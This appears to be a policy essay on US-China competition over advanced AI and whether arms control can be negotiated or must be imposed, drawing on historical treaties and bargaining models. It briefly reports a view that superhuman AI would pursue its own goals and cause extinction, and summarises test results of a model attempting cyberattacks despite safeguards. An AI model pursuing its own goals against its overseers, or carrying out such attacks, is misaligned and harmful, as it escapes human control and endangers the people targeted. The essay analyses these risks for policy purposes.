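# Negotiated Arms Control and Unilateral Enforcement in the Great-Power Rivalry over Advanced AI

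## The rivalry over advanced AI and the ideas needed to discuss it

The United States and China are competing to build and use advanced AI. The term covers the most capable general AI systems of the day and their expected successors, including systems that would outperform human experts in every field. Private companies do most of the building. The two governments support, regulate and sometimes obstruct these companies because they expect the technology to affect military strength and economic growth. To limit the competition, the governments can agree on rules, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for some nuclear weapons, or one of them can set a standard and try to make the other comply.

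*Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, places the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. Other countries take part mostly as chip suppliers, hosts of data centres and customers.

### What the two countries compete over

The rivalry centres on AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust by training the program on very large amounts of data. Training and running models takes computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. The competition therefore covers chip factories and power stations, the models themselves, and their use by armies, intelligence services and ordinary businesses.

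According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), American companies pursue the most capable models with the best chips and a fast-growing stock of data centres, and most keep their designs secret, while China pursues wide adoption of cheaper, open models. Anyone may download an open model's weights and run it on their own machines. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, found that most Chinese developers publish their weights, and that users had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Luong argues that this openness helps Chinese developers stay near the frontier with fewer chips, because wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use.

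China also has more companies in the field. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba are among the best known of the Chinese companies.

### How close they are in late 2026

Chinese AI models are some months behind American ones in capability. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index, and by that index every leading model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, so it excludes any that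 companies have held back.

For a few weeks that summer, the United States seemed to have lost its lead in AI. On July 16, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 then fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September in one widely used ranking, after several American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

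Harder tests separated the models more clearly. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3 on cyberattack tasks and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. Another test asked the models to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

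Some published figures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record. These figures are compatible with a gap of several months, because two models can score almost the same on a test that both nearly pass and still be far apart on harder tasks that only one of them can do. The harder tasks probably matter more for security, which is a reason to prefer the estimates in months.

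By late November the gap may have been widening again. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies, reports that Z.ai is behind schedule with its next flagship model. It also reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. One cause is that OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. Another is a new American rule on Chinese use of overseas data centres, part of the wider chip controls. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

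The American lead is much larger in chips and data centres. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent. The Chinese engineer Wu Hequan described a smaller gap in a September 2026 speech, with 46 per cent for the United States and 21 per cent for China. Li (2026) reported the speech in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, for the state-run Global Times. Wu's figures were for computing capacity in general, not just AI chips, which may explain part of the difference.

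Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that cost about $6.4 billion, as Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates. It has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Huawei is also unlikely to catch up soon in chip production, because it is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of that of Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. China's advantage is in electricity, which data centres use in large amounts. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that China's vast programme of power construction could help it narrow the gap.

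### Why governments treat AI as a security matter

The strongest driver of the race is the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dictate terms to all other states. A few months' lead in ordinary software would hardly justify this fear. It is more plausible if AI systems can disable an opponent's computers and weapons, or if they take over the research that produces their successors, because a short lead could then grow into a long one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat a decisive military advantage as a real possibility, but they consider turning better AI into such an advantage a separate problem that the leading state might fail to solve. Leaders often talk as though the lead were enough. President Donald Trump has said repeatedly that the nation that leads in AI "wins", as ABC News reported before a summit planned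 for September 2026.

Governments also fear third parties. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Open models add to this worry. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, so criminal groups may soon be able to do what only a few companies can do today. Safeguards may not stop them, since Kimi K3's did not prevent the model from attempting attacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it.

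It is also possible that nobody will control the systems. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, expect that AI far more capable than people would by default pursue its own goals and probably cause human extinction. They are among the more pessimistic voices in the debate, but many people in the industry are worried too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development for safety reasons.

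These fears justify different policies. A state that worries mainly about its rival's advantage has reason to hurry and to hold the rival back, while one that worries about terrorists or uncontrolled systems has reason to want its rival to be careful too. Winning the race would not make the rival careful. Amodei's essay reflects both concerns, arguing that the United States should keep its restrictions on chip sales to China and that slowing AI development worldwide will require China's cooperation.

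### What arms control means

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, make it less destructive if it comes, or reduce the cost of preparing for it. Most scholars have followed them. People often take the term to mean fewer weapons, but Schelling and Halperin left open whether cooperation would mean reducing forces, changing them or even adding to some of them. Their main point was that enemies can have common interests, above all in avoiding a war that neither wants.

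By this definition, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, was arms control, although it removed no weapons. Their 1988 agreement to notify each other before test launches of long-range missiles also qualifies, because it lowered the risk that one side would mistake a test for an attack. The definition also covers limits, such as the 1972 ceilings on missile launchers, and bans, such as the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles. For AI, the measures might range from a hotline for accidents and advance notice of very large training runs to a cap on compute or a ban on certain systems. Whether AI arms control is possible may therefore have a different answer for a hotline than for a ban.

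### Anarchy, realism, liberalism and the security dilemma

Any such agreement has to work under what scholars of international relations call anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can make them keep their promises. Anarchy in this sense does not mean chaos, since states trade and conduct diplomacy under it every day. But a state harmed by a broken promise must deal with it alone or find others willing to help.

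Realism is the family of theories that explain the behaviour of states by power and insecurity under anarchy. A state cannot know what a stronger rival will want in ten years, so realists expect it to guard its own position and put little trust in commitments that nobody can enforce. Liberalism is the family of theories holding that states can cooperate despite these conditions. The term does not refer here to the political left or right. Liberals point to institutions that make cheating easier to detect, interests that rivals share, and voters, companies and officials at home who gain from cooperation.

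The security dilemma matters to both families. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of it in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978). Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The second state responds, and both may end up worse off even though neither wanted a fight. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether a state can tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. When attack is easier and the preparations look alike, even a peaceful state has reason to arm.

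Cyber security is a clear case in AI. If the United States uses a model to find and repair flaws in its own networks, the same model can also find flaws in Chinese networks, and nobody in Beijing can tell from outside which it is doing. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made a complaint of this kind in September 2026, when he named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as systems that make it easier to find weaknesses in software and turn them into weapons, ABC News reported. If China responds with a similar model, Americans will have the same trouble telling its purpose.

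### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Most experience with arms control between great powers comes from nuclear weapons, and people often compare advanced AI to them. These comparisons are misleading in at least three ways.

Private firms build AI, whereas governments commissioned and owned every nuclear weapon and could carry out a treaty with their own forces. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that accepts a limit on AI must therefore impose it on firms with their own investors and competitors. Firms also act without waiting for a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, created the defences against distillation that have slowed Chinese developers.

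A finished AI model is also a set of files that people can copy, unlike the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb, which is scarce, hard to make and possible to count. Once a developer has published the weights, no government can recall them, which is why AISI speaks of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Proposals to control AI tend to concentrate on the chips because they are physical objects that few companies can make.

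AI also has widespread civilian uses. Nuclear technology has them too, but power stations are distinct from warheads, and inspectors have long experience of telling civilian fuel programmes from military ones. The same AI model, running on the same chips, may write code for a bank and plan an attack on a network. A limit strict enough to matter militarily would therefore also cost businesses money, and inspectors checking compliance would be examining machines full of commercial secrets.

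None of this rules out limits on advanced AI, but it makes the nuclear record an uncertain guide to how the United States and China might reach them. Can the two states restrain their rivalry through rules both accept, perhaps with help from a third party they both trust, or will limits last only where one state writes the rules and can force the other to obey?

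## How to tell a negotiated rule from an imposed one

A negotiated rule is one that each party helped to shape and could have refused without being punished. An imposed rule is one that a single party writes and backs with penalties on others who never consented. The two are easy to confuse. Governments sometimes sign terms they had no part in writing, so a signature alone is weak evidence that a rule was negotiated, and a bargain that nobody forced can still leave one side with much less than the other.

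### Five questions about any rule

Five questions help to place a rule between these poles:

1. Who wrote it?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. Who judges whether a state has broken it?
4. Who punishes a breach?
5. What happens to a state that refuses it?

The most important questions are who wrote the rule and whether each party could have refused it, because the definition of a negotiated agreement depends on the answers. Who judges and punishes violations is a separate matter. In unilateral enforcement, one state decides for itself that another has broken a rule and acts on that decision. This is common under anarchy, even after a freely negotiated treaty, because the parties usually have no court or police to turn to. Unilateral enforcement suggests that a rule was imposed only when one party alone has the right, or the strength, to enforce it.

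The answers are matters of degree. One side may draft a text and the other win changes to it, which falls between joint authorship and dictation. The answers can also conflict, as when a state helps write a rule but would face sanctions if it left the talks. And a rule may apply to everyone on paper but restrict only some in practice. If Washington and Beijing banned training runs above a size that only American companies could afford, the ban would for now restrict only the United States. A freeze on the number of AI chips each country owns would instead preserve the American lead, even though its wording would also be the same for both countries.

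### Compellence

Some rules look negotiated because the pressure came before the signing. Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, for a threat meant to make another state act. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep a state from starting something. A state can deter by drawing a line and waiting, but to compel, it has to make the first move and often has to keep inflicting harm until the other side gives way.

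Compellence is therefore harder than deterrence. It needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand. The demand also needs a clear end point. "Stop where you are" is simple, but "go back" leaves open how far. The target must also believe that the pressure will end once it complies, and that no second demand will follow. Schelling thought people who were used to deterrence tended to neglect these assurances.

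One of his smaller examples is from June 1945. French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and their commanders announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The army could not do without them, so it left without Truman sending any soldiers. Slow pressure like this suits a state that controls something its rival needs, and American controls on chip exports are based on the same idea.

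Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence affects what kinds of arms control a state can hope to impose. A ban on a weapon that nobody has built only requires states not to build it, so deterrence may be enough to uphold it. An order to destroy weapons or shut down a programme requires action. Schelling observed that even a demand to stop something already under way is partly compellence, because the state making it needs to set a deadline and may have to act first, although the demand can be clear if the activity is well defined. By this reasoning, a state would find it easier to enforce a ban on future AI systems than to make a rival close data centres that are already running.

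### Go-it-alone power

A state can also lose from an agreement that it joined without being threatened. According to the Holy Cross Library's catalogue summary, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that voluntary members of an international arrangement may end up worse off than they were before it existed. They stay because the states that benefit have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of them would still gain if the losers left. Once the winners have gone ahead, no state can return to the old situation.

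In a hypothetical case, a strong state and a weak state each value the present situation at 5. The strong state can set up a new arrangement worth 6 to it if the weak state stays out and 8 if the weak state joins. For the weak state, joining is worth 3 and staying out is worth 1. It freely chooses to join, because 3 is better than 1, but ends up 2 worse off than it began. If going ahead alone were worth only 4 to the strong state, less than the present 5, the weak state could refuse and expect the plan to collapse.

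One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. After Canada and the United States signed their own free-trade agreement in 1988, Mexico could no longer keep the old arrangement. It could either join them or accept that a competitor would have better access to the American market.

Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credited Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions they would avoid if they followed balance-of-power reasoning, but disputed Gruber's explanation of why such institutions had multiplied. It is also hard to show that a state lost, because that requires knowing what would have happened if the strong state had done nothing, and the old situation may have been ending anyway.

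A rule of Gruber's kind still counts as negotiated if the weaker state had a say in the terms and nobody would have punished it for refusing. But the state's consent is poor evidence that it gained from the rule. Judging whether a state was free to refuse therefore means checking both whether anyone would punish it for refusing and whether someone has already removed the position it would otherwise return to.

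### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on February 6, 1922, to stop a race in battleship building. The text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and other large gun-armed warships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No single ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The parties also agreed to stop building most new capital ships for ten years, and the three largest navies had to disable their surplus ships within six months of the treaty taking effect.

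Japan's ceiling was 60 per cent of the American one. Japanese naval planners had demanded at least 70 per cent, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, and the American planners would not go above 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest permitted size. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the lower figure in exchange for a promise that the United States and Britain would not strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, gave up little by this because he did not expect Congress to support such defences anyway.

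Hughes pressed hard for the ratio. He telegraphed his ambassador in Tokyo to do his utmost to keep the Japanese from insisting on a change (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, US State Department). According to a US Army history, American codebreakers had also broken Japan's diplomatic code, without Japan's knowledge, and learned the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept. This made the negotiation uneven, but Japan could still have refused.

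Kato agreed over loud protests from the naval officers in his delegation, arguing that Japan needed good relations with the United States and sound public finances, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. His argument about money reflected something close to American go-it-alone power, since without a treaty the United States could have outbuilt Japan. But the comparison with Gruber's losers is imperfect, because the treaty also limited American building, so Japan probably did better under it than it would have in an open race.

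The parties created no inspectorate or penalties. They promised to tell one another the size and dates of replacement ships, and any of them could call a conference if it judged that changed circumstances had affected its security needs. Any party could end the treaty at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, at the first opportunity. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Tokyo called for an end to the ratio system. Secretary of State Cordell Hull, in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (1934), expressed regret but conceded that any nation may decline to renew a treaty and that disarmament has to rest on agreements "voluntarily entered into".

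The Washington treaty was therefore a negotiated agreement with unequal terms. Japan had been free to refuse it, and the same freedom let Japan's leaders end Kato's bargain when they no longer thought it better than the alternative.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet counterproposal, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On June 14 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to represent the country on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed placing the technology under an international authority. The authority would own or manage every activity dangerous enough to lead to a bomb, and license and inspect the rest. In his speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after states had agreed on a system of control, put it into operation and set punishments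 for violators.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy all existing ones within three months of the convention taking effect, with arrangements for control to follow. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so the ban would have fallen entirely on it at first.

The two governments also disagreed about punishment. Under the UN Charter, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions. Baruch wanted no veto for a state that had broken its promise on atomic weapons. He feared delay, because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he told a closed committee in July that his plan did not leave punishment to national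 governments alone, because the Security Council could impose sanctions. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

The quarrel over the veto may have mattered less than either man supposed. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, argued publicly that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, whatever the voting rules. Zaidi and Dafoe agree in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), and think Baruch so oversold the issue at home that he left himself little room to compromise.

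Defenders of the plan saw it as an extraordinarily generous offer, because the United States alone had the most powerful weapon in history and proposed to give it up and share the knowledge behind it. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the offer as a guarantee to eliminate the entire American stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico all supported it in the Commission's debate on June 19, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). Defenders can also argue that it would have been reckless to destroy the bombs in return for a signature, with no means of checking Soviet compliance, when the United States was rapidly demobilising and Soviet troops remained in the middle of Europe. Baruch reminded his audience that earlier treaties based only on renunciation had failed.

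Soviet leaders saw the plan as a demand that others submit while the Americans kept their monopoly, and Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov said so to the UN General Assembly in October 1946. The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet raw materials, with no equivalent American disclosure at that stage. Wallace made the same criticism from inside the American government. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and thorium and of its scientific progress, and Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little.

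Both readings fit the text. The plan was one-sided in its early stages and generous in its final one, so a government's view of it depended on whether it believed the final stage would come. Schelling's point about assurances applies, although Baruch was making an offer, not a threat. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix the stages in advance, which would have provided some assurance. But he also made the American contribution subject to the country's constitutional processes and to a control system "becoming fully effective", a phrase that a suspicious reader in Moscow could think left plenty of room for delay.

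Probably neither government was ready to carry out even its own proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviets were doing much the same. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files.

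The Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. Nobody punished the Soviet Union for refusing, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949. Whatever Washington intended, the Baruch Plan remained an offer, and it would have bound the United States last.

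### The 1972 agreements

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and the two governments could bargain as equals. After two and a half years of talks, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site per country. The treaty restricted defenses out of concern that a country able to defend itself might be tempted to strike first, or that its rival might fear this and build more missiles.

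The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 on land and up to 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and up to 950 on submarines. The United States had accepted an inferior ratio in launchers, as Japan had in warships in 1922. The United States could tolerate this because the freeze did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and it led in both. Congress approved the agreement but asked that any future treaty give the two sides equal limits.

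Each government checked on the other with its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, and both promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. They set up a joint commission to discuss complaints, but it could not rule on them or penalise anyone. In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Reagan administration declared it a violation. Soviet officials denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The United States had judged the breach by itself, but the Soviet Union had the same right to judge American conduct and used it to complain about American radars.

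Either side could leave the missile-defence treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 because he wanted defences that the treaty prohibited. The rough equality that had produced the treaty was gone by then, and Russia, which called the decision a mistake, had no means of stopping it.

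In 1972, however, each government helped write the terms, had to give something up, and could have continued the arms race if the talks had failed. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a purely negotiated rule.

### Resolution 687 and the invasion of Iraq

Iraq had no choice about disarming in 1991. It had invaded Kuwait the previous August, and a coalition led by the United States had driven its army out by the end of February. On April 3 the UN Security Council set the conditions for a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, give up any nuclear weapons programme, and let UN inspectors supervise the work. It also had to pay compensation and recognise its border with Kuwait. The economic embargo would stay in place meanwhile.

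Iraq's ambassador called UN Security Council Resolution 687 "a very bad resolution" and told reporters he did not know whether his government would accept it (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Iraq accepted it three days later. The alternative was a continued embargo, with foreign troops still in the south and the war not formally over. The Peace Agreements Database classes the resolution as a unilateral document with the Security Council as its only party, which seems right despite Iraq's formal acceptance.

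Even so, Resolution 687 differs from a rule dictated by one state. Twelve of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, and only Cuba voted against. Iraq had already accepted the Council's authority by joining the UN, and had promised not to seek nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council also mentioned the goal of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but it set obligations for Iraq alone.

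The embargo was compellence of the kind Schelling described, a punishment that continues until the target acts. It also had the weakness he identified, a lack of assurance that compliance would end the punishment. The Council had offered to end the ban on Iraqi oil exports once Iraq disarmed, but in 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraqi officials had obstructed inspectors long before then, so the missing assurance cannot explain all their behaviour, but it did give them less reason to change it.

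For most of the following decade, UN inspectors reported on Iraq's conduct and the Council decided how to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* lists 39 further resolutions on the subject between the end of 1991 and the end of 2002. In Resolution 1441, of November 2002, all fifteen members agreed that Iraq was in material breach of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply, but they did not agree on who would decide whether it had complied.

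When the United States and Britain could not win support for another Security Council resolution, they invaded Iraq in March 2003, arguing that its violations had revived the authority to use force that the Council had granted in 1990. France, Russia and China held that only the Council could decide whether the violations justified force. The inspectors in Iraq were asking for more time. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and in 2004 they concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

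The 2003 invasion of Iraq was unilateral enforcement in the sense used here, even though several governments took part, because they acted on their own judgement instead of the UN Security Council's. It also went beyond compellence. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes the threat of pain, which works best when held in reserve, from brute force, which works only when used. Until March 2003 Iraq's government could in principle have satisfied its opponents by changing its behaviour, but the invasion removed the government and with it that choice.

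### Scoring the four cases

In the table, a score of 0 means the answer points to negotiation, 2 means it points to imposition, and 1 means it falls in between. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because authorship and refusal matter more than the other criteria.

| Case | Who wrote it | Whom it binds | Who judges a breach | Who punishes it | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
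| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 1: American ratio, with Pacific base limits that Japan demanded | 1: all five navies, with unequal ceilings | 0: each party for itself | 0: no penalties | 1: no punishment, but a building race that Japan could ill afford |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never in force) | 1: an American text, open to amendment | 1: all states, but the United States disarms last | 1: an international authority | 1: the other signatories, with no veto | 0: no punishment; the Soviet Union builds its own bomb |
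| US-Soviet agreements, 1972 | 0: both governments | 0: both, with different ceilings that each accepts | 0: each for itself, with a joint commission for complaints | 0: no penalties; either side may leave | 0: an arms race that both can sustain |
| Resolution 687, 1991, and the 2003 invasion | 2: the Security Council, with no Iraqi vote | 2: Iraq alone | 1 under the Council; 2 in 2003, when the United States and Britain decide | 1 under the Council; 2 in 2003, when they invade | 2: a continued embargo and the risk of renewed war |

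## Why realists expect the stronger side to impose terms

The naval limits of 1922 and the missile limits of 1972 roughly followed the strength of the states that signed them. Iraq, which had just lost a war, had no say in its terms at all. Realists think agreements between rivals generally work like this, and that an agreement on advanced AI would too. Their argument has five steps:

1. No authority above states can make them keep their promises.
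2. Advanced AI may shift power from one state to another quickly and lastingly.
3. A state that gains such power cannot credibly promise not to use it.
4. Each state therefore watches what its rival gains, as well as what it gains itself.
5. Agreements therefore reflect the balance of power and last only as long as that balance does.

Scholars developed most of this argument decades ago, with armies and nuclear weapons in mind. The claim about AI is newer and is the part most open to doubt.

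### Why states distrust promises

The modern version of the argument begins with Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz assumed only that states want to survive. Nobody will rescue a state that trusted the wrong neighbour, so each has to look after itself.

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from similar assumptions. States live under anarchy, each can do the others some harm, and none can be certain what another intends. They want above all to survive, and they plan accordingly. Mearsheimer does not assume that any state is malicious, but even a friendly state's intentions can change quickly.

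Mearsheimer concludes that states try to become the most powerful and to stop any other state from doing so. They often cooperate, but their treaties and organisations reflect the distribution of power and have no independent effect on how states behave. On this view, a treaty between unequal states will favour the stronger one, and the parties will drop or rewrite it when their relative strength changes.

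A realist would consider it ordinary prudence for a government not to stake its citizens' safety on a rival's goodwill, which it cannot observe and which the rival's next leader may not share. By this reasoning, an American official should want to keep the lead in AI, and a Chinese official should refuse any freeze that would make the American lead permanent.

*The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), by the liberal scholars Keohane and Martin, points out that governments invest heavily in international institutions, which would be odd if institutions did nothing. Realists can answer that strong states use institutions to get their way, but that concedes that institutions have some effect. Mearsheimer's claim also fits the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty only loosely. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but the United States did not give notice of withdrawal until 2001. It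 may have stayed partly because it had no large missile-defence system ready to build, but a treaty that simply followed the balance of power should have ended sooner.

### The commitment problem in numbers

Two states could understand each other's intentions perfectly and still fail to make a deal. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly, there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may not reach it is a commitment problem, in which one side will later have the power and motive to break the bargain.

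In a simple version of Fearon's model, two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year. Each state values each year's prize at 0.9 times the previous year's, so permanent ownership is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war would settle ownership permanently, with a one-time loss of 1 to each side. One state is declining and would win a war with probability 0.5 now, but only 0.1 from next year on.

For the declining state, the values are:

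- fighting now: 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4
- fighting next year: 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0

Sharing the prize equally for ever would be worth 5 to each state, which is better for both than the 4 they would get from war. But the rising state will not keep to equal shares. Next year its rival would get nothing from fighting, so the rising state can demand the whole prize and expect the other to give in. The most it can credibly offer is all of this year's prize:

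- best peace offer: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

Since 4 is more than 1, the declining state attacks now. The rising state would much prefer peace, which on these terms would be worth 9 to it, while war is worth only 4. It would promise to be moderate later, but both states know it would have no reason to keep that promise, so the promise would not prevent the attack.

The result depends on who sets the terms. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes all the demands. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) assumes only that no state will accept less than it could get by fighting. Next year the rising state could get 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from a war, so it might leave its rival as much as 2 of the total of 10. That raises the best peace offer to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is still less than 4.

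As Fearon observed, the declining state in this example fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Neither side is greedy or misinformed, and the declining state does not expect its rival to attack. German leaders had a similar fear in 1914, when Russia's military power was growing. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would not have been worth making, because Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia was stronger. Fearon thought this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he did not think it caused the war by itself.

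Better information would not necessarily help either. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after it became surer of Hitler's aims. Talks that help Washington and Beijing understand each other may prevent some mistakes, but they cannot give either government a reason to keep a promise ten years later.

If Chinese leaders believe that an American lead in AI will turn into lasting military dominance, they are in the position of the declining state. Nothing would hold Washington to its assurances once it had that dominance, so Beijing might be tempted to act early, by force or by sabotaging American AI projects. American leaders would face the same temptation if China seemed about to overtake them.

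### How a limit on power can keep the peace

The example also gives arms control a purpose. The declining state fights because its chances are about to collapse, so an agreement that stops the collapse removes the reason to fight. Suppose a limit on the rising state's weapons keeps its rival's later chance of winning at *q* instead of 0.1. The best peace offer becomes:

1 + 0.9 × (10*q* − 1) = 0.1 + 9*q*

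This is at least 4 when *q* is about 0.43 or more. Under Powell's more generous assumption, a *q* of 0.23 is enough. The rising state also gains from the limit, even though the limit restrains only its own power. When *q* is 0.43, it can expect about 6 from peace and 4 from war. Fearon made the same point about European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

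Slowing the shift can prevent war just as stopping it can. If the declining state's chance fell from 0.5 to 0.1 over eight years, by 0.05 a year, it would never have reason to fight. In the first year the best offer would be worth 0.1 + 9 × 0.45 = 4.15, slightly more than the 4 from war, and the offers in later years would also be enough to prevent war. Realists who fear a sudden American breakthrough therefore have some reason to support a limit on the pace of AI development, even one that leaves the United States ahead in the end.

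But the limit must be hard to break. If the rising state could abandon it and regain its full advantage within weeks, the limit would be just another promise about the future. Dismantling chips would reassure a rival more than pledging to leave them idle, because replacing them takes time.

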